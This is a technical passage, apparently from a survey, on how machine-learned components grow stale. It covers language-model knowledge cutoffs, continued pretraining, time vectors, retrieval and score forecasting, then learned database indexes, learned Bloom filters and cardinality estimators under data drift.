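Rewording had a similar effect on other tests. Scores on some programming problems had clearly declined after the cutoff, but no longer did so when o4-mini rewrote the descriptions in a way that left the same solutions valid. For questions about events listed on Wikipedia, rewording reduced the decline but did not always remove it. GPT-4o-mini still lost 5.0 points after its cutoff, compared with 7.6 with the original wording.

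Zhang and colleagues do not claim that a steady score means the test material was absent from training. They also can't explain why accuracy rose, although they suggest that newer papers may contain more easy results. The study is good evidence that mathematical ability doesn't fade at the training cutoff, but it gives no reason to expect the same for questions whose answers change, such as who a city's mayor is.

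### Continued pretraining

A developer can update the weights by continued pretraining, which trains the finished model on newer text with the same next-word objective. In *TiC-LM* (2025), Li and colleagues tested ways to do this repeatedly on 114 successive snapshots of the web. The best method used learning-rate schedules designed for a series of updates and mixed in a fixed share of replayed older text. On general web text, its loss was close to that of a model retrained from scratch, and it used 2.6 times less computation. The best amount of old text to replay depended on the subject.

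In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models with web pages collected after each model's cutoff, up to mid-2025. The main training set contained 6 billion tokens of text that a filter had rated as highly educational. They tested the models on Daily Oracle before and after the update. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a model can't gain by favouring the most common answer.

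| Model | Change on events before cutoff | Change on events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff, and the average change was +0.043. Repeating the training of two models changed their scores by up to 0.015, so the results in the last two rows could be noise.

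The average score over thirteen tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its original value for every model. Scores on individual tests changed more. OLMo2-1B fell from 57% to 50% on a test of common sense, and OLMo2-7B fell from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic, but both models had offsetting gains on other tests.

Learning what had happened explains only part of the improvement on news questions. Öncel and colleagues wrote further questions from pages published after their last training snapshot, so the updated weights could not have contained the outcomes. Five of the six models still improved on these questions, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. More recent background knowledge may have helped the models predict the outcomes, or the models may have become better at answering this kind of question. OLMo2-7B's results support the second explanation, because its true/false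 accuracy rose more on old events (16.7 points) than on new ones (12.2 points). Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence of new knowledge, because five of the six models gained more on events after the cutoff than on events before it.

### Answers gained and lost

Öncel and colleagues conclude that the updates caused no catastrophic forgetting, because average scores on older events held steady or rose. Yet many individual answers changed from right to wrong. On true/false questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo2-7B's answers changed from wrong to right on 25.3% of questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%, a net gain of 12.2 percentage points. The paper's separate table of accuracies shows a rise of only 9 points, from 54% to 63%, so the exact net gain is uncertain.

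Across 191 pairs of results from different models and training settings, gains and losses rose together:

share of answers lost ≈ 0.60 × share gained + 0.025.

On this line, an update that gains 10% of answers loses 8.5%, and one that gains less than about 6% loses more than it gains. According to Öncel and colleagues, this happens because many facts share the same weights, so a change that adds one can disturb others.

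Some of the losses must also be due to chance, just as two equally accurate networks can fail on different cases. If a model is guessing on 40% of the true/false questions and the update replaces those guesses with new random ones, 10% of all answers change from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Comparing two copies of the model, updated on the same text in a different order, would show how many answers change for this reason alone.

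Old web pages probably explain why the averages did not fall much. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in each new crawl had never appeared in an earlier one. Many of the revisited pages had not changed, so each crawl repeated much of what the models had already learned. Models might forget much more if a developer removed every old page.

But the same re-crawled pages can also keep a model out of date. If most of them still name Reed as mayor, continued pretraining strengthens the outdated answer. RedPajama ended up with a 2019 version of Wikipedia in this way. A developer who cares about a fact that has changed should therefore check that newer text about it outweighs the old.

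A short series of updates did no obvious harm to Llama-3.2-3B. Öncel and colleagues updated the model three times, each time on six months of text. Its score on events from 2020 to 2023 was 0.536 at the start and 0.535 at the end. On events from early 2025, its score rose from 0.507 to 0.589, almost the same as after a single update on all the text (0.591). Three rounds are too few to show the slow loss of plasticity that appears over long series of updates.

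The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, mattered more than the amount of text. For two of the three models compared, training on 40 billion tokens chosen with a looser quality filter worked no better than training on the 6 billion. Gemma-3-1B's news scores peaked at a learning rate of 0.00003 and fell below their starting level at ten times that rate, while its average on general tests was still rising. A developer who tunes the update using only general tests could therefore make the model less accurate on the facts the update was meant to refresh.

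How a model was originally trained also affects how easily it takes in a new fact. In Zhao and Zhu's experiments, models that had read biographies in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a change of employer or a fact about a new person. They approximate the number of steps as

N ≈ D/(ηA‖g‖),

where D is how far the new answer's log-probability starts below the old one's, η is the learning rate, ‖g‖ is the size of the first gradient, and A is a constant fitted to the experiments. For the smallest models trained without dates, the date-ordered version started 1.27 times as far behind but had a gradient 2.82 times as large. The formula predicts that it needs 45% as many steps. It actually needed 58% (51 steps instead of 88). The price was poor recall of earlier years, which rules out simple date ordering for a model that people also ask about history.

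### Time vectors

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2024), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, treat an update as an object that can be added and scaled. They start from a model with weights θ₀, train a copy on text from one month or year t until it has weights θ_t, and subtract:

τ_t = θ_t − θ₀.

The result, a time vector, lists how much each weight changed. Adding τ_t to θ₀ gives the model for period t. Nylund and colleagues found that the vectors of neighbouring periods lie close together. Mixing the vectors of two periods, as in θ₀ + ½τ_2015 + ½τ_2019, produced models that did better on the years in between, without further training.

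The two lines fitted earlier to y = x² show why a mixture can work. One is x − 1/6, for inputs between 0 and 1, and the other is 3x − 13/6, for inputs between 1 and 2. The line halfway between them is 2x − 7/6. On inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, it has an average squared error of 0.068, while each of the original lines has 0.151.

Extrapolating past the last period is riskier. Repeating the change from the first line to the second gives the line 5x − 25/6. Its error on inputs between 2 and 3 is 4.0, about three times the 1.34 from keeping the second line. The best line's slope rises by the same amount each time, but its intercept falls by more each time, so repeating the last change gets the intercept wrong. There is no more reason to expect a large network's weights to change in a straight line.

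To adapt a task to a later year, Nylund and colleagues use text from that year. Suppose they have labelled news articles from 2015 but only unlabelled text from 2019. They take the vector trained on unlabelled 2019 text, subtract the one trained on unlabelled 2015 text, and add the result to the 2015 task vector. This can avoid the need for new labels, but it can't produce a model for a year that hasn't happened yet. Mixing vectors also can't recover a fact that neither period's text contained, such as the name of a third mayor when one model names Reed and the other names Diaz.

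### Looking facts up instead

A system can also leave the weights unchanged and supply current text with each question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to the question and puts them ahead of it in the model's input, and the model uses both to generate an answer. Someone can then correct a fact by replacing a document.

Dai and colleagues tested this on Daily Oracle by supplying up to five news articles per question, all published before a set cutoff date. Mixtral-8x7B was more accurate when the cutoff was closer to the event, and its accuracy dropped for events just after each cutoff. A collection of documents therefore also has a cutoff date, and needs regular updates just as the weights do.

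Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse when given only articles from before its own cutoff than when given no articles at all. Articles from after its cutoff improved its accuracy substantially.

Dai and colleagues then gave the models the article each question came from. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. They conclude that the models' representation of language was out of date and that retrieval can't replace continued pretraining. This is plausible, since Thomas and colleagues found that web text shifts in ways that raise the loss. But the questions may also have become harder, and the models still refused to answer some questions even with the article. Giving the same articles to an original model and an updated copy would show how much of the decline comes from old weights.

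| Problem | Retrieval | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A fact has changed | Works if the search finds current text and the model follows it | Works if newer text outweighs the old |
| An event is too recent | Works as soon as someone adds a document | Works after the next update |
| Language or topics have shifted | Helps little | Helps |
| Side effects | A bad document affects only the questions that retrieve it | Unrelated answers can change |
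| Cost | Search and extra reading for every question | Training for every update |

The weights and a retrieved article can disagree, for example when the weights favour Reed and the article names Diaz. Following the article is right if it is newer than the weights. If the weights come from 2025 and the article from 2019, following the article replaces a correct answer with an old one, which may be part of what went wrong for Llama-3-8B. An instruction to always trust the article corrects outdated answers when the article is newer, but causes this error when it is older.

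Comparing dates would help, but usually the article has a date and the fact in the weights does not. The model's published cutoff can differ by years from the date of the fact's source. It is safer to keep the documents much newer than the weights and to remove old ones about facts that change. Historical questions are an exception, because someone who asks who was mayor in 2019 needs the old article.

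### Forecasting a model's score

However a team keeps its model current, it has to judge how well the model will answer questions nobody has asked yet. Benchmarks usually combine questions from many years into one score. Thomas and colleagues argue that this throws away useful information, and that a model's yearly or monthly scores should be treated as a time series to forecast.

Suppose a model's accuracy on questions from five successive years is 80%, 78%, 75%, 71% and 67%. The average of the first four scores, 76%, overestimates the fifth by 9 points, while the fourth score alone overestimates it by only 4.

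They tested this with 19 open models on 12 datasets, including medical questions, patents and legal citations. Forecasting from the latest year's score alone reduced the average error by about a third compared with pooling all earlier years. With monthly scores the reduction was about a fifth, and methods that also model the trend did even better. Scores could rise or fall over time. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, got worse at predicting scientific citations and better at answering questions about news.

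Better forecasts also helped in choosing between models. When Thomas and colleagues chose a model for the coming year by its forecast score instead of its pooled score, they picked a model more than two points worse than the best about half as often. Using only the latest month's score didn't help, because it corrected errors that all the models shared and so left their ranking the same.

Four of the 12 datasets end in 2022 or earlier, before the published training cutoffs of the models tested, so changes in score on them come from differences in difficulty or in how well the training text covers each year, not from the time since training ended. A recent score is still the better guide for these datasets, but the results don't show how fast a model declines after its training data end.

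Thomas and colleagues also compared models trained on all web text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually had a lower loss on the next year's general web pages and medical papers, but no clear advantage on arXiv papers. Choosing between the two models by the latest yearly evaluation identified the better one 97% of the time. On general web text, choosing by a five-year-old evaluation did so 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

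## Learned database indexes, filters and size estimators

A database that uses a trained model still keeps the stored records, so it can check the model's predictions against them. A language model that answers from its weights alone has nothing to check an outdated fact against. In a database, a learned index predicts where a record is, a learned filter predicts whether a key is present, and a learned estimator predicts how many rows a query will return. All three go out of date as the data change, with consequences ranging from a slightly slower search to a failure to find a stored record.

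### An index that predicts positions

A database often keeps its records sorted by a key, such as a customer number. To find a record quickly, it normally uses a B+-tree, in which each node compares the key with a few boundary values and leads to a smaller range. A learned index computes the position instead. Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sig2Model*, describe a common form, which fits a straight line to each segment of keys:

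position = a × key + b ± E,

where a and b are trained weights and E is a limit on the error. The database then searches the records within E places of the prediction. On data that don't change, they put such lookups at two to ten times the speed of a B-tree.

Suppose a table has 10 million records and E is 100. The search covers 201 records, and a binary search, which halves the range with each comparison, needs at most 8 comparisons, compared with 24 for the whole table. Now someone inserts 10,000 records with keys below the one a user wants. The weights still give the old prediction, but that user's record is 10,000 places further along. A search confined to the old range would wrongly report that the record doesn't exist.

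The database can avoid this by widening the search. Each insertion or deletion moves a record by at most one place, so after n changes the record is within E + n places of the prediction. Here that means 10,100 places on either side, or 20,201 records, which takes 15 comparisons. If the database hasn't counted the changes, it can still use the sorted order to check whether the range is wide enough. If the key is higher than the last one in the range, the record must be further along. Drift therefore slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong. The database can limit the slowdown by searching the whole table once the prediction no longer helps.

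*Residual-Entropy Accounting for Routed Atom-Budgeted Learned Indexes* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) analyses indexes that combine a prediction, a guaranteed range and an exact search. If many positions in the range remain likely, the search work grows roughly as log₂(1 + Δ), where Δ is the error limit. Raising Δ from 100 to 10,100 only doubles the work, as the logarithm rises from about 6.7 to 13.3. If users keep asking for the same few records, the search can take much less work.

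The alternative is to correct or rebuild the model. In this example, adding 10,000 to b would fix the prediction for every key above the insertions. If the insertions are scattered, keys move by different amounts, and no single correction works. Heidari and colleagues add a series of smooth steps to the predictions, each rising near a group of insertions, and retrain only when the index reaches its limit on steps. They also leave empty slots where they expect new keys. If a search within E fails, the system searches exhaustively and signals that the model needs retraining.

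Compared with earlier learned indexes that accept updates, a newer one reportedly reduces retraining overhead by a factor of 20 and handles up to three times as many queries per second. Two of the earlier indexes, LIPP and DILI, retrained about once every 500 updates. A third, ALEX, retrained less often but took much longer each time. Queries have to wait during retraining, so even an index that always gives correct answers can become too slow to use.

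### Throughput under controlled drift

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *NeurBench*, built a benchmark that lets a tester choose the amount of drift. They measure it with a drift factor:

d = [KL(P‖M) + KL(P′‖M)] / (2 ln 2), with M = (P + P′)/2.

P and P′ are the old and new distributions, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x)) over all values x. The factor d is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. For example, if all the keys start in the lower half of the key range and a random half of them move to the upper half, d is 0.31.

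Zhao and colleagues train a diffusion model to produce data with a chosen d. The model generates records by gradually removing noise from random numbers. A second network, trained on later snapshots of real data, steers each step towards the requested drift while preserving the correlations between columns. To check the method, they generated a 2017 version of a film database from earlier snapshots. The generated data slowed learned query planners by about as much as the real 2017 data did.

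In the index tests, each index was built on data from Facebook, and records were then inserted and deleted until the data reached the chosen drift, d, while the total size stayed constant. As d rose, throughput, measured in operations per second, fell for all three learned indexes, most of all for LIPP, but stayed fairly steady for a B+-tree. The table shows how far each index searched within its final node or, for LIPP, how many levels it descended.

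| Index | No drift | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B+-tree, average search bound | 3.47 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| ALEX, average search bound | 3.43 | 4.09 | 4.13 | 4.22 |
| XIndex, average search bound | 4.56 | 5.18 | 11.62 | 12.84 |
| LIPP, average search depth | 2.28 | 2.84 | 2.98 | 3.23 |

The bound rose by 5% for the B+-tree, 23% for ALEX and 182% for XIndex, which collects new keys in a separate buffer before merging them. ALEX had a slight advantage over the B+-tree without drift but had lost it by the time d reached 0.1.

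The test cannot show how much of these declines comes from staleness, because the learned indexes partly adjust themselves as records arrive and no index was rebuilt from scratch on the drifted data for comparison. The drifted data may also be harder to fit. Throughput also depends on the index's design. Zhao and colleagues built another learned index that adapts the size and splitting of each node to local drift, and at d = 0.5 its throughput was 32% higher than that of the next best learned index.

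### A filter that predicts membership

Before reading a file from disk, a database can use a Bloom filter to check whether the file might contain a key. The filter is an array of bits that all start at 0. To add a key, the database uses several hash functions to turn it into positions in the array, then sets the bits there to 1. A lookup checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the key is definitely absent and the database skips the file. If all are 1, the key is probably present, although other keys may have set those bits. A Bloom filter can therefore give false positives, which cause unnecessary reads, but never false negatives. A false positive rate of 1% requires about 9.6 bits per key.

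A learned Bloom filter puts a classifier in front of an ordinary Bloom filter. If the classifier scores a key above a threshold, the key is reported as present. Otherwise the database checks the ordinary filter, which serves as a backup and contains every stored key that scored below the threshold. If the classifier accepts 700,000 of a million stored keys, the backup has to hold only the other 300,000, which takes 2.9 million bits instead of 9.6 million. The design saves space if the classifier is smaller than the difference, about 0.8 megabytes, and rejects nearly all absent keys.

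Each of the million keys either passes the classifier or is in the backup, so none of them can be a false negative. Keys inserted later don't have this guarantee. Suppose 375,000 new keys follow a different pattern and the classifier rejects 300,000 of them. Unless someone adds those 300,000 to the backup, it will accept only about 1% of them by chance, and the filter will report the rest as absent. When a user looks up one of the keys reported absent, the database will skip the file and return nothing, with no error message.

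The database can prevent this without retraining by running the classifier on each new key and adding the key to the backup if the classifier rejects it. But the backup then holds twice as many keys as planned, and its false positive rate rises from 1% to about 16%. An ordinary Bloom filter built for the original million keys would reach only about 4% after the same insertions. The old weights therefore still slow the database, and eventually the team will want a larger backup, a retrained classifier or both.

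Retraining can cause false negatives. If the new weights reject 30,000 keys that the old weights accepted, the old backup filter won't contain those keys. The team has to rebuild the backup from the complete list of keys, using the exact weights that will go into service, because even rounding the weights can push a key's score below the threshold.

The classifier's false positive rate can also rise while the stored keys stay the same, if users start asking for absent keys that resemble the stored ones. An ordinary Bloom filter largely avoids this because hashing scatters similar keys across the array.

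### How a wrong count leads to a slow query

Before running a query, a database chooses a plan, partly by estimating each step's cardinality, the number of rows it will produce. Suppose a shop wants the customer details for every order that used a certain discount code. One plan looks up each customer separately, which takes one millisecond per order. Another reads the whole customer table once, which takes 500 milliseconds. If ten orders used the code, separate lookups are faster, taking 10 milliseconds in total.

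After a promotion, 100,000 orders have used the code, but an estimator with old weights still predicts ten. The database chooses separate lookups again, and they take 100 seconds instead of half a second. The user sees a slow page but no error, and the result is correct because the plan reads the real orders and customers.

Researchers usually measure such mistakes by the q-error, which is the larger of the estimated and true counts divided by the smaller. Here it is 10,000. But a large q-error is harmless if it doesn't change the plan. If the true number were 300, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 30, and separate lookups would still be faster.

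### Accurate on fixed data, late on changing data

*Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2021), an early comparison of five learned estimators and nine traditional ones on four datasets, found the learned estimators accurate but slow to update. On fixed data, the best learned estimator beat the best traditional one on nearly every measure. On the largest dataset, with 11.6 million rows, the largest q-error was 16 for a neural network called Naru and 231 for the best traditional method. But Naru took more than four hours to train on that dataset, even with a graphics processor, while ordinary databases collected their statistics in seconds.

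They then compared the five learned estimators with three ordinary database systems on changing data. They added 20% more rows and spread 10,000 queries evenly over a period of length T. If an update takes time t, the old model answers a share t/T of the queries, so a 75-minute update in a 100-minute period leaves 75% of them to the old weights.

The database systems gave steadier results because they updated almost immediately. Some learned estimators didn't finish updating within the period, and others finished but were still inaccurate. With 50-minute periods on the largest dataset, a commercial database did about 100 times better than DeepDB, a learned estimator that updates quickly but did not capture the change in how the columns were related. On one dataset, extra training passes through the data at first lowered Naru's error over the whole period, but further passes raised it because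 the old weights stayed in use for longer.

Wang and colleagues made the test deliberately harsh by sorting every column separately, which creates the strongest possible correlation between columns, and sampling the new rows from the result. The models are also several years old, so the results are better evidence of the trade-off between accuracy and update time than of what current estimators can do.

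Some errors were unrelated to the model's age. When Wang and colleagues narrowed a query's range, the true count fell, but the estimate from a model made of decision trees rose by 61%. They warn that such models can fail silently, which makes it hard to tell an ordinary error from a bug.

In *Updateable Data-Driven Cardinality Estimator with Bounded Q-error*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared old and updated weights on the same data. Updating lowered Naru's largest q-error from about 6,000 to 23, so nearly all of that error came from staleness. The largest q-error of MSCN, a network that learns from past queries, fell only from about 4,000 to 1,000.

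According to the paper that introduced the ICE estimator, neural networks are slow to update because information about each row is spread across all the weights. Adding a row therefore means adjusting all of them, while a tree index changes only the nodes on one path. ICE is a tree index with counters added. It samples rows from the relevant part of the index and can count small results exactly. Adding a row to ICE took 6.2 microseconds, compared with 453 for Naru, and its largest q-error was 12. However, each estimate took 8.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.7 for MSCN, and ICE has to keep an index of the data, while a neural network has to keep only its weights.

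### Correcting the counts that matter

Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026), in *SWatcher+*, keep the learned estimator and add exact counts only where they are likely to speed up a query. Their system works as follows:

1. When a query arrives, replace or adjust the model's estimates for any conditions whose exact counts the system tracks. Then correct the estimates for joins, which combine tables, using factors saved from earlier queries.
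2. After a slow query, use the database's cost formula to check whether the true count for a condition would have produced a better plan. If the estimated gain is large enough, start tracking that condition. Stop tracking conditions that no longer help.
3. Whenever someone inserts or deletes a row, update every tracked count that it affects.
4. Retrain the model when the number of tracked conditions exceeds a limit, which was 600 in the tests.

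The signal for retraining is therefore the number of mistakes that slow queries down, not the average error. The results are also easy to compare, because the time spent retraining and the delay caused by old weights are both measured in seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with PostgreSQL, an open-source database, on 16 types of query from a standard benchmark. Each test mixed 3,000 queries with 60 days of updates that replaced all the rows in the changing tables. They compared the system with retraining every 10, 20 or 30 days, using whichever interval worked best for each query type. With MSCN as the estimator, total running time was between 44.3% and 101.4% of the time with scheduled retraining, and lower for 14 of the 16 types. The range was 56.1% to 99.5% with a second estimator, JGMP, and 87.8% to 98.8% with a third, Naru.

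The table shows one query type in detail, in seconds. Overhead includes retraining, producing estimates and updating counts.

| Method | Retrainings | Running queries | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 1,088 | 5 | 1,093 |
| Every 10 days | 6 | 1,014 | 178 | 1,192 |
| Every 30 days | 1 | 1,035 | 44 | 1,079 |
| SWatcher+ | 0 | 986 | 31 | 1,017 |

Retraining every 10 days made the queries 73 seconds faster in total but took 172 seconds, so it was worse than not retraining. SWatcher+ never retrained the model, so its advantage here came entirely from correcting 13% of the queries. This result therefore doesn't show that it chooses better times to retrain.

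More accurate counts did not guarantee faster queries. LEO, an older method that corrects every error above 5%, kept 90% of its q-errors below 1.2, compared with about 2.2 for SWatcher+. But updating so many corrections was slow, and LEO's total time was 1,206 seconds.

For three query types, supplying exact counts for single tables made between 16% and 33% of queries at least 50 milliseconds slower. This happens because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the model estimates that 100 orders match a condition and the database assumes that half of them have a matching delivery, which gives 50. If 1,000 orders actually match and 5% of them have a delivery, the estimate of 50 is correct. Correcting only the number of orders raises the estimate to 500, ten times too high. SWatcher+ reduces this problem by also correcting the estimates for joins.

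The tests don't fully show how the system would perform in ordinary use. Each test contained a single type of query, and Liu and colleagues used training queries to set a separate threshold for each type, above which a query counted as slow. A real database handles many types at once and may replace its data much more slowly than the tests did.

### What stands behind the model

The harm from old weights depends on whether an exact structure supplies the final answer.

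| Use of the model | Source of the final answer | Harm from old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Index with a widening search | Sorted records | Slower lookups |
| Filter with an up-to-date backup | The file itself | Unnecessary reads |
| Filter with an old backup | None for most new keys that the classifier rejects | Missing records |
| Estimator used to choose a plan | The rows that the plan reads | Slow queries |
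| Estimate shown to a user as a count | None | A wrong number |

A correct answer can still take far too long. The time an index lookup takes is limited, because the database can always search the whole table instead. The discount query has no such limit unless the database checks the plan as it runs. If the database counted the matching orders and switched plans after 500, it would spend at most half a second on separate lookups and another half second reading the customer table. The query would then take about one second instead of 100, however wrong the estimate was.

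A conventional component behind the model can help even if that component isn't exact. Zhao and colleagues tested three learned query planners under drift, including Bao and Balsa. Bao only gives hints to PostgreSQL's ordinary planner, while Balsa builds its own plans. Balsa's performance fell more than Bao's and varied more between queries, although it found better plans for some queries. Periodic retraining helped the learned planners regain their advantage over PostgreSQL.

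Exact structures also make it easier to detect that weights are out of date. A lender may wait months to learn whether a prediction was correct, but an index lookup immediately reveals the record's true position, and a finished query reveals the true row count for most of its steps. The database can detect a filter's false positives when it reads the file and finds nothing. It can't detect false negatives this way because it never opens the file, so the only way to find them is to test the filter on keys known to be stored.
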